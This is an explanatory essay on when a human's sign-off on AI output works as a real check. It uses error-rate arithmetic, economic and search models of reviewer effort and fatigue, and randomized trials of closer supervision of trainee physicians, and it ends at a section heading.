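# Human sign-off on AI output: what makes it a real check

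## What a sign-off is and when it counts as a check

A human sign-off is a person's recorded approval, required before an AI system's output is used or its action goes ahead. The person who gives or withholds it is the reviewer. A doctor signs off by accepting a diagnosis that software has suggested, and a programmer does so by clicking "allow" before a coding assistant deletes a file. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them (BMJ, 2026). AI agents carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, and many stop along the way to ask their user for permission to continue.

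A person who reviews each AI output before it takes effect may stop mistakes, but may also approve the output without looking, or look and notice nothing wrong. Both kinds of approval leave the same entry in the log. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) states that having an overseer present does not make the oversight reliable.

### Gates and checks

A reviewer's position in the process is distinct from what the reviewer does there. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the position by cause and effect. If the process cannot produce its output without the person's contribution, the person is a "gate". If the output appears by default and the person can only stop or change it, the person is a "switch". Someone who must approve before a computer acts is a gate, while someone who has thirty seconds to object before it acts is a switch,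 even though a well-known scale of automation treats the two arrangements as neighbouring steps. On this account, a person whose sign-off is mandatory is always a gate, however routine the sign-off has become.

A person can be a gate without checking anything, because someone who approves every output unread is just as necessary to the process as someone who studies each one. Baum and Laux accept this and say that people also need the capacity, information and authority to make their position effective.

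Their paper also contains the missing idea, in a remark about a monitor whose approval nobody requires. When the monitor watches an output go by without stepping in, the output is unchanged, but the watching still matters because the monitor would have stepped in if the output had been defective. Applying the same idea to the gate gives a definition: a sign-off is meaningful, and counts as a check, if the reviewer would have withheld it or corrected the output had the output been wrong.

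A sign-off counts as a check if the reviewer would have stopped the output had it been wrong, so effort alone is not enough. A doctor who approves a correct dose without reading it has not checked it, even though the patient gets the right drug. A colleague who reads the same order slowly, but has no access to the kidney test that would reveal a wrong dose, has not checked it in that respect either. Whether a sign-off is a check also depends on the kind of error, since a reviewer may reliably stop a tenfold overdose and reliably miss an allergy. A single approval of a correct output doesn't show whether the reviewer would have stopped a wrong one. Estimating how often they would have stepped in takes many outputs, some of them wrong.

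### Catch rate, false rejection rate and escape rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. It is the counterfactual definition turned into a number. On its own it is easy to game, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer stops, records that cost. The escape rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and that the reviewer approves anyway. It follows from the catch rate and from the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before review:

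escape rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and two reviewers each go through all of them and reject 20. One reviewer is careful, and 18 of the outputs she rejects are wrong. The other rejects at random, and since one output in 50 is wrong, his 20 rejections include 0.4 wrong outputs on average.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (average) |
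|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 18 | 0.4 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 2 | 19.6 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 2% |
| False rejection rate | 0.2% | 2% |
| Escape rate | 0.2% | 1.96% |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |

Without any review the escape rate would be 2%, so the random reviewer has achieved almost nothing. Yet both reviewers approve 98% of what they see, so nobody could tell them apart by their approval rates. The share of outputs a reviewer rejects equals error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false rejection rate. Even someone who knows the error rate and the rejection share can't work out both the catch rate and the false rejection rate from this one equation. Here a 2% rejection share fits any catch rate from 0% to 100%, given a suitable false rejection rate. The high approval rates recorded for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could likewise come from attentive or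 inattentive users.

An approval rate limits the share of errors a reviewer can have caught. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer rejected only two, the reviewer caught at most two of the 20, or 10%. But calculating that limit requires the error rate, which an organisation seldom knows without an independent way of finding errors.

A low escape rate can also mislead. If the AI system improves until only 0.2% of its outputs are wrong, the random reviewer's escape rate falls to just under 0.2%, about what the careful reviewer achieved with the worse system. The review is still random, so the outputs are safer only because the system improved. That may be acceptable to the people who use them, even though the sign-off adds almost no protection.

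All three rates count errors equally, though errors are rarely equally serious. A reviewer who stops 18 spelling mistakes and passes two lethal doses also has a catch rate of 90%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses a broader standard, under which effective human oversight makes harms both less frequent and less severe, including harms that the human intervention introduces. This is a good reason to report catch rates separately for serious errors and to take false rejections seriously, because a reviewer who stops a correct treatment may hurt the patient.

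### How hospitals supervise trainee physicians

Medicine had to solve a version of this problem long before AI, because new doctors learn by treating real patients. After medical school, physicians in the United States and Canada train for several years as residents. Residents examine patients, write notes, and order tests and drugs. A fully qualified physician, called an attending, supervises them and is responsible for the patients' care.

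The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits American residency programmes. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) makes the attending physician "ultimately responsible" for the patient, though every physician shares in the responsibility for their own work. It defines three levels of supervision. In direct supervision, the attending is in the room for the key parts of the encounter or follows it live by video or a similar link. In indirect supervision, the attending is not watching but is immediately available to advise and can step in to supervise directly. In "oversight", the loosest level, the attending is available to review the case and give feedback after the trainee has delivered the care. First-year trainees start under direct supervision, and programmes then extend their authority according to their ability and the patient's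 condition. A proposed revision, *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026), keeps these definitions.

The word "oversight" can mislead because its meaning varies by field. Writers on AI use it for almost any kind of human control. In a residency programme, it means a review that comes too late to stop anything, so it involves no sign-off on the care.

Supervising physicians more often monitor trainees' work indirectly than watch it, according to *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a research synthesis. Much of what they know about that work comes from spoken case presentations. In the usual structure, described in *What do we transfer in case discussions?*, the resident tells colleagues who have not seen the patient about the main symptom, history, physical examination findings, possible diagnoses, any further tests, the diagnosis and a proposed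 treatment. *Comparing oral case presentation formats on internal medicine inpatient rounds* points out that supervisors can use the presentation to find gaps in a trainee's knowledge or reasoning.

People listening to a trainee present a case are less able to find a mistake in the examination itself. If the trainee missed a lump, the presentation won't mention it. Listeners are also influenced by how the case is presented. *What do we transfer in case discussions?* lists pacing, economy and a tone neither unsure nor arrogant among the marks of a good presentation, and a trainee can manage all of these while being wrong about the patient. This is why raw data is important, meaning whatever the output is about (the patient, the image, the file, the exact command) rather than its author's account of it.

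Gilchrist, Hatala and Gingerich (2021), in *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments*, watched ten pairings of attendings and senior residents on Canadian hospital wards, for two days each. The pairs would "run the list", going through the care decisions for every patient assigned to the team. At other times the attending went to the bedside, or checked work afterwards that the resident had done alone. One attending went to the bedside routinely, even with "zero concern" about the resident. Trust could also lead an attending to supervise too little. One attending, impressed by how a resident handled team meetings, began arriving late, then stayed in the background, then stopped coming, and found a couple of days later that some things could have gone better. The study is too small to show how common this is, particularly as the researchers sought out attendings known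 for adjusting their supervision to the trainee.

A countersignature is the attending's signature on a trainee's note, order or report. Its meaning is unsettled. Victoroff (2012), in *Electronic health records*, satirised what different people take a signature to mean. The plaintiff's lawyer believes that the signer has examined every word and verified every claim. The doctor who co-signs all day believes that the function is "purely ceremonial", that most items concern matters nobody can now influence, and that the duty is to keep the work moving. This satire by a physician and risk consultant is not evidence of how often doctors sign without reading, but the ambiguity is real, because a countersignature may allow a treatment to go ahead or may only complete a file after the treatment is over.

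Hospital supervision is a useful comparison for AI sign-off because the structure is so similar. In both, a competent but fallible author does the work, and a busier, more expert reviewer approves it and takes responsibility by signing. Hospitals have also used this arrangement long enough that researchers have studied what changes when supervision becomes closer or looser.

Reviewing an AI system's work differs from supervising a medical trainee, though. ACGME requires supervision assignments to last long enough for the attending to assess the trainee's knowledge and skills, whereas an AI system may change with any update. Unlike an AI system, trainees share responsibility for the work and have careers that depend on being right. The reviewer may also be less expert than the AI system, as in Mitchell and colleagues' example of an experienced software developer who uses an agent to write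 code in an unfamiliar programming language.

### What people sign off from AI

A reviewer checking AI advice, such as a diagnosis suggested from a scan, usually has the raw data and can form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Drafts are harder to check. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note, but by the time the doctor reviews it, they may have only their memory of the conversation to check it against. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* observes that clinicians must then detect omissions and changes of emphasis that may not be apparent from the text. A missing symptom is harder to notice than an invented one, which the doctor can at least see in the note.

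Agents add more points at which a person can approve, such as when an agent presents a plan before it starts. A reviewer can catch a bad plan at this point, but can't tell whether the agent will later depart from a good one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nonetheless treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

With a permission prompt, a person approves or refuses one action just before it runs. The prompt can show precise raw data, down to the exact command, and a refusal comes in time to prevent harm. But there are so many prompts that attention suffers. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one after another until they stop paying close attention, a state known as "approval fatigue". A single action can also look harmless when the danger lies in the sequence, as when an agent reads a confidential file and later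 posts text to a public site.

The reviewer may instead wait for the finished work, often shown as a diff, a line-by-line display of changes. Seeing related changes together makes them easier to judge. Whether this review comes early enough depends on the task. The reviewer can reject a proposed change to a program with little harm if nobody has installed it yet. If the agent has already sent emails, the reviewer can still decline to call the job done, but it is too late to block the emails.

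In all three cases, the reviewer is often the person who gave the agent its task and is waiting for the result. An attending also wants the ward's work finished, but is not usually asked to supervise a trainee who is doing a personal task for the attending.

### Conditions that might make the difference

Whoever designs an approval step can alter at least four things about it: the time available for each item, the reviewer's access to raw data, accountability (whether the reviewer expects to answer for a wrong approval), and caseload (the number of items or trainees one reviewer handles in a given period). Baum and Laux note that two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the machine or through it. A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary has to form it through the machine. Caseload differs from time because a reviewer with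 five unhurried minutes per item may still be much less alert at the eightieth item than at the third.

Other lists overlap with this one. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* that involving a clinician is not enough for meaningful oversight of medical AI. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises their four requirements: the clinician must know the system, have enough time to evaluate its output, have the authority to dispute its advice and be able to intervene in practice. They want hospitals to build these in at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, instead of relying on individual clinicians' vigilance for safety.

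Time is the only item on both lists. Authority and the ability to intervene look more like preconditions. If a manager routinely overturns a reviewer's refusals, or the software offers no workable way to refuse, the reviewer can't really stop the output, and more time or better data will not help. Knowledge of the system helps in a different way, because a reviewer who has it can judge where errors are likely and spend the available time there.

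Reviews of medical AI supply the items missing from van de Sande and colleagues' list of four. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* includes the ability to inspect the underlying clinical information, which is the same as the raw-data condition. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* addresses caseload, warning that a nominal human in the loop is not enough when clinicians face too many automatic recommendations. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives a more psychological list, citing an argument that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (roughly, the means to know what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. Listing any of these items amounts to predicting that a reviewer who has it will stop more wrong outputs, and that prediction could be wrong.

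Accountability's effect is the hardest of the four to predict. A reviewer who expects to answer for errors may check more carefully, which would raise the catch rate, or may reject more of everything, which would raise the false rejection rate as well. The responsibility may also be only formal and change nothing. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* cautions against confusing formal responsibility with effective control of risk, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* objects to placing the whole burden on a clinician who cannot inspect the system's training data or modify its updates.

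## Models of how much a reviewer checks

Economists had a model of how people approve work without reading it well before AI agents existed. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. A reviewer whose sign-off is mandatory has formal authority, but whoever wrote the output may still have real authority.

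### Why an uninformed superior approves

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is bad enough that nobody should pick blindly. Each person puts in some effort, which sets their chance of learning what every project is worth. The subordinate then proposes his favourite. If the superior has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite, overruling him if they differ. If she has learned nothing, her best choice is to approve his proposal, because on average it is worth something to her. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping.

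How hard she investigates depends on what she stands to gain. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, α the fraction of B she can expect from her subordinate's favourite, and e the chance that he is informed. She gets B if she is informed and αeB on average if she isn't, so becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B. For example, this is 75% of B if α and e are both 0.5, but only 19% if both are 0.9. She therefore has less reason to investigate when he is more likely to be informed and his favourite project is worth more to her. This fits the attending in Gilchrist and colleagues' study who stopped coming to a trusted resident's meetings.

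Overload has the same effect. Suppose the burden of the superior's effort depends on the total attention she gives her subordinates. Each extra subordinate makes it harder to give more attention to the others, so she gives less to each. If the burden rises with the square of total attention and the subordinates' own efforts stay the same, doubling their number halves her chance of being informed about any one of them. She still signs everything, but makes fewer of the decisions herself. Urgency also reduces how much she checks. In a version where investigating delays the project, she gives up sooner when the deadline is short, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without looking at all.

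Aghion and Tirole also find a benefit in loose supervision. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to search for good projects, so a firm may do best with superiors who are too busy to interfere. This could well apply to a medical trainee, but it is much less plausible for an AI system, which has no obvious reason to make less effort because a person might reject its output.

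An uninformed superior still has some power in one variant of the model. If some projects would harm her and the subordinate has evidence she can verify, she can withhold approval until he shows her that his proposal wouldn't. A reviewer could likewise refuse to sign off until the raw data is attached.

Subordinates in this model propose bad projects because they want something different from their superiors, whereas AI outputs are often wrong because the system made a mistake. The superior also learns everything or nothing, but a reviewer can read half a document. A model of searching for errors accounts for both differences better.

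### How long to look for an error

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI draft, using mathematics from a 1946 US Navy report on searching for targets. The draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the worker takes k minutes on average to find it, and is no more likely to find it in the tenth minute of looking than in the first. The chance of having found it after V minutes is then

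catch rate = 1 − exp(−V/k)

With k = 5, checking catches 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten, but it never catches all of them.

An error that the worker finds costs R minutes to repair. One that gets through costs c minutes downstream, often to somebody else. The expected cost of checking for V minutes is therefore

V + q × [catch rate × R + (1 − catch rate) × c]

Each catch saves c − R minutes. After V minutes, a little more checking finds errors at a rate of (q/k) × exp(−V/k) per minute, so it is worth continuing as long as

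q × (c − R)/k × exp(−V/k) > 1

At V = 0 this condition becomes q > k/(c − R). Call that threshold q\*. If the AI's error rate is below q\*, checking costs more than it saves, even in the first minute. If the error rate is above q\*, the best checking time is where the two sides are equal:

V = k × ln(q/q\*)

Lijo takes k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error takes ten hours to sort out. The threshold is then 5/590, or 0.85%. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time. At the start, each minute of checking saves 11.8 minutes of later work. The saving per minute shrinks as the worker keeps checking, and after 12.3 minutes, another minute of checking saves only about a minute. By then the worker has caught 92% of the errors, and the escape rate is 0.85%.

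The escape rate equals the threshold for any error rate above the threshold. If the AI's error rate falls to 2%, the best checking time falls to 4.3 minutes and the escape rate stays at 0.85%. The improvement saves time but doesn't make the approved work more accurate until the AI is good enough that nobody should check it. The catch rate also drops, from 92% to 58%. The reviewer has adjusted sensibly to a better AI, but an auditor might take the lower catch rate for carelessness.

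### Changing one condition at a time

The same formulas give a rough idea of the effect each review condition could have. The variations in the table are illustrative calculations, not results from Lijo's paper. Each starts from the case above, with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and changes one thing. The last column adds up the checking, repair and downstream costs, whoever bears them.

| What changes | Checking time (minutes) | Catch rate | Escape rate | Expected total cost per output (minutes) |
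|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% | 18 |
| Two-minute limit | 2 | 33% | 6.7% | 43 |
| Reviewer bears a tenth of c | 0 | 0% | 10% | 60 |
| Poor access to raw data (k = 20) | 21.6 | 66% | 3.4% | 43 |
| Reviewer believes q is 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5% | 52 |

A reviewer with a two-minute limit misses almost eight times as many errors as one who does the full check. A high caseload has the same effect in this model, because a reviewer with 240 outputs to check in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, even if nobody sets a limit.

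Spreading those minutes evenly wastes many of them if the reviewer can tell which outputs are likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs each have a 42% chance of being wrong and the other 80 each have a 2% chance, which still averages 10%. If the reviewer has 200 minutes, spending two on each output gives an escape rate of 6.7%, while spending ten on each of the risky 20 and none on the rest gives 2.7%.

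When raw data is hard to access, each error takes longer to find, perhaps because the reviewer has to open the patient's record in another program. With k = 20, the reviewer spends much longer on each output and still misses four times as many errors. Half as many errors escape as under the two-minute limit, but the total cost is about the same because the reviewer spends so much more time. If k rises to 59 minutes, checking no longer lowers the total cost. If the raw data is missing, as when an AI scribe leaves a symptom out of a note and the doctor has forgotten it, the doctor can't find the error however long they check.

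Accountability affects c. A reviewer who bears only a tenth of the downstream loss weighs 60 minutes where the organisation weighs 600. Their threshold is 5/50, or 10%, which is how often the AI is wrong, so they have no reason to start checking. A reviewer who bears a fifth of the loss checks for 3.9 minutes and lets through 4.5%. One who bears half checks for 8.8 minutes and lets through 1.7%. These reviewers are doing what suits them, not being lazy or confused, but the organisation is worse off as a result.

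*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this gap between worker and institution. In its model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result, with the same kind of detection curve. When the institution has more at stake than the worker, the worker may gain from delegating while the institution loses, even if the worker is unbiased and has no mistaken beliefs. Better AI can make this worse, because people who are poor at checking may hand over work they used to do themselves. A wider range of workers verify when the institution pays them for verification it can observe.

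Lijo assumes that the reviewer always repairs an error soundly, but in Huang and colleagues' model the worker has to redo the task and may get it wrong. A worker who couldn't do the task well therefore has less reason to look for errors in the output. This is relevant to the developer who reviews code in an unfamiliar language. A reviewer who can refuse the output is in a better position, because stopping a harmful action is useful even if nobody present knows how to do the task properly.

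The last row of the table describes a reviewer who has the time, the data and the motive to check, but stops after 50 seconds because they think the AI is ten times more reliable than it is. Lijo shows that if a reviewer overrates the AI by a factor m but still does some checking, escapes are multiplied by m and the total cost rises by k × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes, which is 33.5 minutes here. Underrating the AI by a factor of ten adds only 7 minutes. Reviewers who are unsure how good the AI is therefore do better to be too suspicious than too trusting.

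Such a belief can also persist despite experience. In 100 outputs there are ten errors, and the over-trusting reviewer's quick look finds 15% of them, or 1.5 on average. A reviewer who assumes they catch nearly everything will take this as confirmation that the AI is wrong about 1% of the time. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* reports related work by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, who found that the setting in which a person supervises a machine can itself prevent them from learning whether the machine's decisions are better. To correct the belief, the reviewer needs an estimate of the error rate that doesn't depend on what they noticed.

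The conditions also interact. Raising the over-trusting reviewer's time limit from two minutes to 20 has no effect, because they stop after 50 seconds. An experiment that gave such reviewers more time would find no benefit, even though more time greatly helps reviewers who would use it.

### A reviewer who tires

The search model treats the third output of the day the same as the eightieth, given equal time. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer who gets worse after a certain number of reviews. An AI agent proposes actions, such as deleting files or deploying code, and a software guard gives each one a risk score. Low-scoring actions run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to a person. That person catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is their capacity. After that, their chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with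 each further review, until it reaches a floor of 20%. If C is 25, the reviewer hits the floor at the 65th review.

Turan ran this on 125 actions, labelling 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy is to escalate 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones still get through. Escalating everything lets 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy is to escalate 72% of actions, which lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when everything is escalated.

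Adding one harmless action near the start of a session of more than 65 reviews pushes 40 later reviews one step down the fatigue curve. Each loses two percentage points, for a total loss of 0.8 of a fully alert review, and the reviewer gains nothing from checking the harmless action. Escalating an action is therefore worthwhile only if it is dangerous enough to justify the loss on later reviews.

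These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not measure, and Turan describes them as a direct consequence of that assumption. Only experiments can establish how real reviewers decline over a session. The formula has no term for rest, so breaks do not reduce the reviewer's fatigue. It also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, which makes the figures for missed danger too low. About two thirds of the actions are dangerous because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, so the best escalation rate for ordinary work could be quite different.

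### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer misses 20% of errors, a second who also misses 20% seems to bring the figure down to 20% × 20% = 4%. The correct formula is

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% only if their misses are independent, meaning that the second catches errors the first missed at the same rate as errors in general. If both miss the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing new and the combined miss rate stays at 20%. If each catches everything the other misses, it falls to zero.

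Two reviewers can miss many of the same errors even if they work separately. Suppose that three quarters of errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other quarter are hard and each reviewer misses 65%. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all errors. If their misses are independent within each group, both reviewers miss 0.25% of the easy errors and 42% of the hard ones, or 10.8% of all errors. That is nearly three times the 4% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. Two reviewers who read the same misleading AI summary could both miss even more.

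In the search model, a reviewer needs eight minutes to reduce the miss rate to 20%. Another eight minutes by a second reviewer would reduce it to 4%, but so would another eight minutes by the first. The second reviewer therefore adds only extra time, unless they have different knowledge or different raw data, or are fresher.

A second reviewer may not help at all. With the 12.3-minute check, a second reviewer who trusts a colleague to have done it expects only 0.85% of outputs to be wrong, which is right at the threshold for checking, and so doesn't check. If each reviewer expects the other to do the full check, neither does any, and the 10% of outputs that are wrong all go out with two signatures. Aghion and Tirole derive a similar result for several superiors who share the benefit of a project. Each has less to gain from investigating and hopes that another will do it. If the burden of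 effort rises with the square of effort, adding superiors lowers the chance that any of them is informed. In their model, adding superiors does help if each can reach a certain chance of being informed without effort but can't exceed it however hard they try. Nobody then does less, so the chance that none is informed is the product of their individual chances of being uninformed.

### What the models can't establish about people

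A few of the assumptions in these models are doubtful for people who review AI outputs. Lijo's formula for checking time depends on the exponential catch rate. It fails with other plausible curves, although under any curve, a reviewer who trusts the AI more never has reason to check longer. Lijo tested some of the predictions, but on an AI model reviewing short financial briefs, with the costs written into its instructions. When the AI reviewer was told that 3% of drafts were wrong and the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when it was told the true rate. But when Lijo varied the error rate and stated it truthfully, the AI reviewer checked either everything or nothing in nearly every review, where the formula predicts a gradual increase. Nine lookups also covered every line, so a full check caught every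 planted error, which the exponential curve doesn't allow. A permission prompt with a single command is similar, because the reviewer soon finishes reading it, and the check then depends on whether they understand the command.

Fitting a model to real reviewers is hard. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate their model's parameters from records of clinicians who made diagnoses with and without AI, but they describe this as a mapping from data to parameters, not a validation. For one clinician with 38 cases, they infer that checking caught 9.3% of the AI's errors. The AI alone was right in 14 cases (36.8%) and the clinician with AI in 15 (39.5%), so one more correct diagnosis would have doubled the estimate.

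The best human evidence here is on Aghion and Tirole's model. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned it into a computer game and ran it with 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. Players worked in pairs and spent points for a chance to see a set of hidden cards. One player in each pair, the chooser, had the right to pick a card. Choosers who had learned nothing followed their partner's recommendation about 95% of the time, as the model predicts. Effort, measured by the points spent, fitted the model less well. Choosers generally spent more than predicted and their partners less, and between 30% and 50% of partners spent nothing. Still, when Fehr and colleagues changed the payoffs, effort largely moved in the predicted direction.

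That is some reason to trust the models on whether a condition raises or lowers effort, and to distrust them on how many minutes someone will spend. If reviewers who feel that the decision is theirs also overinvest, as the players in control did, that may even be good news. But reviewers of AI outputs don't have a table listing the price of every level of effort, as the players did, and many review all day, whereas the main game lasted only ten rounds.

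The models also can't show whether accountability would raise the false rejection rate, because Lijo's reviewer never raises a false alarm and Turan's simulation counts only missed danger. There is still little evidence from real use. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee these systems in practice.

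## Trials of closer supervision of trainee physicians

Research on trainee physicians is further along, because a few hospitals have randomly assigned closer or looser supervision and compared the results. Random assignment matters because attendings tend to supervise most closely where they expect trouble. Without it, patients of closely supervised trainees could do worse even if the supervision helped them.

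### Attendings on the morning round

*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) reports a nine-month trial with 22 attending physicians on the general medical service of a large teaching hospital. Residents there go from patient to patient each morning on "work rounds". The attending joined these rounds for patients already on the ward under closer supervision, and was available but didn't join under standard supervision. Each attending worked both ways, in random order, so the trial could compare each one's results under the two arrangements.

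Standard supervision already included a good deal of checking. The Canadian Medical Association's appraisal, *No reduction in medical errors with increased direct supervision of resident teams*, reports that attendings in both arms saw newly admitted patients with the residents. Attendings giving standard supervision went over the established patients in the afternoon, at "card flip" rounds.

To count errors, five research nurses searched medical records, incident reports and pharmacy reports, and asked the ward nurses about problems. Four physicians then classified each suspected incident without knowing how the team had been supervised, according to MedPath's *The Effect of Intensive Inpatient Attending Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, a copy of the trial's registration. They counted preventable harm and near misses. The results cover 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days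 (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). In the table, interns are first-year residents.

| | Standard supervision | Closer supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Average time discussing established patients | 202 minutes | 202 minutes |
| Time interns spoke | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
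| Senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care favourably | 80% | 100% |

Errors were 15% less frequent under closer supervision. If the supervision made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five (P = .21). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 36% fewer errors, which would be a major gain for patients, to 9% more, which would mean that the extra supervision did harm. The trial therefore neither shows a benefit nor rules one out.

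The trial was probably too small to show whether closer supervision reduces errors. A rough calculation from the width of the confidence interval suggests that if closer supervision prevents 15% of errors, a trial of this size had only about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take five or six times as much data. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarised the trial for colleagues, concluded that an attending's presence on work rounds "does not improve patient safety". That conclusion is too strong, and CMA's view that the question is still open fits the numbers better.

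The attendings saw a clearer difference. All 20 who gave ratings rated the quality of care favourably when they had joined the rounds, compared with 16 of 20 when they hadn't. The residents saw no difference in quality, according to CMA. The attendings may have been right, since the error count leaned towards closer supervision and quality involves more than avoiding errors. But they knew which arm they were in, and they would remember the problems that came up on rounds but not the ones everybody missed, much like the over-trusting reviewer in Lijo's search model. Reviewers who are asked whether their sign-off improves the output will probably say that it does, and an organisation shouldn't treat their answer as a measurement.

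The trial can't give a catch rate either. Errors per patient-day depend on how many mistakes the residents made and how many somebody stopped, and closer supervision could raise both. Interns spoke less and felt less autonomous with the attending there. If they also prepared less carefully, as Aghion and Tirole's model of subordinates would suggest, they may have made more mistakes while the attending caught more. The total also includes near misses, some of which are near misses only because a colleague stepped in. An attending who stops a wrong dose at the last minute may therefore turn a harmful event into a near miss without changing the total.

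CMA notes that the attendings in the trial were highly rated teachers who had made a career of resident education. Their standard supervision may have been better than most, which would leave less for closer supervision to improve.

### Specialists on site at night

*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) tested a larger change on much sicker patients. The trial ran for a year in a 24-bed intensive care unit (ICU) at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, where three residents worked every night. In randomly chosen weeks, an intensivist (a fully qualified specialist in intensive care) was also there from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, the residents could telephone the daytime intensivists or the fellows (physicians training in the specialty).

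Among 1,598 patients, having an intensivist on site at night had no detectable effect on length of stay or survival. In the ICU, 19% of patients died when an intensivist was there on their first night and 18% when not. The confidence interval for deaths is wide, from 10% fewer to 28% more with an intensivist. Patients with an intensivist left the unit at 0.98 times the rate of those without one, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.09, so a large benefit for length of stay is unlikely. Kerlin and colleagues also found no significant benefit where they most expected it: among patients admitted at night, among the sickest, and in the summer months when the residents were newest.

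Most of the residents who answered a survey nevertheless thought the night-time intensivists improved care. Fewer than half of those eligible replied, and Kerlin and colleagues acknowledge that they worded the questions positively. Still, this is the second trial in which the doctors involved believed care had improved but the outcome data did not confirm it.

As in Finn's trial, the comparison group also had supervision. The unit expected residents to review every new admission and critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within an hour, in person or by telephone. On a typical control night, the intensivists at home took two calls and the fellows took another two. Kerlin and colleagues suggest that a specialist at the bedside may add little when a well-trained resident can phone one, or may save too few patients for a trial of this size to detect.

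Length of stay and death are also insensitive measures of whether somebody caught an error. If an intensivist corrects a poor choice of antibiotic at 2 a.m., six hours before the day team would have, the patient might have survived and left on the same day even without the earlier correction.

### Other comparisons of closer supervision

 

Most other studies of trainee supervision measured something other than errors. In *The Effectiveness of Direct Supervision by an Attending*, Malgieri, Kendall and colleagues (2023) studied 20 residents in their first weeks of anaesthesia training. Each day for 16 days, they randomly paired each resident with either an attending or a senior resident, who stayed in the operating room throughout. The new residents rated the attendings' supervision slightly higher, at 3.88 out of 4 against 3.77, and were about equally anxious with both. Malgieri and colleagues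 did not count errors. They call both arrangements safe, an inference from an earlier survey that linked low supervision ratings to trainees' self-reported errors.

Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc (2012), in *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios*, randomly assigned 54 residents to a supervisor who was distant, immediately available or in the room during a simulated emergency. They conducted a qualitative study, searching transcripts of the conversations for themes, although the design is close to ideal for measuring a catch rate because the researchers control the case and can know the right treatment.

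Jed Gonzalo and colleagues at Penn State detected no change in the quality of care after their hospital introduced overnight supervision by a hospitalist, a doctor who mainly treats patients in hospital. This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have hidden an effect. At a public hospital in Los Angeles, *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* tested teams with a lower caseload and two or three trainees per attending instead of five. Residents and attendings said they had more time for patients and better teaching. Length of stay, readmissions and deaths did not differ, but the smaller teams treated only 184 patients, far too few to reveal a modest effect on deaths.

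### Where closer supervision did help

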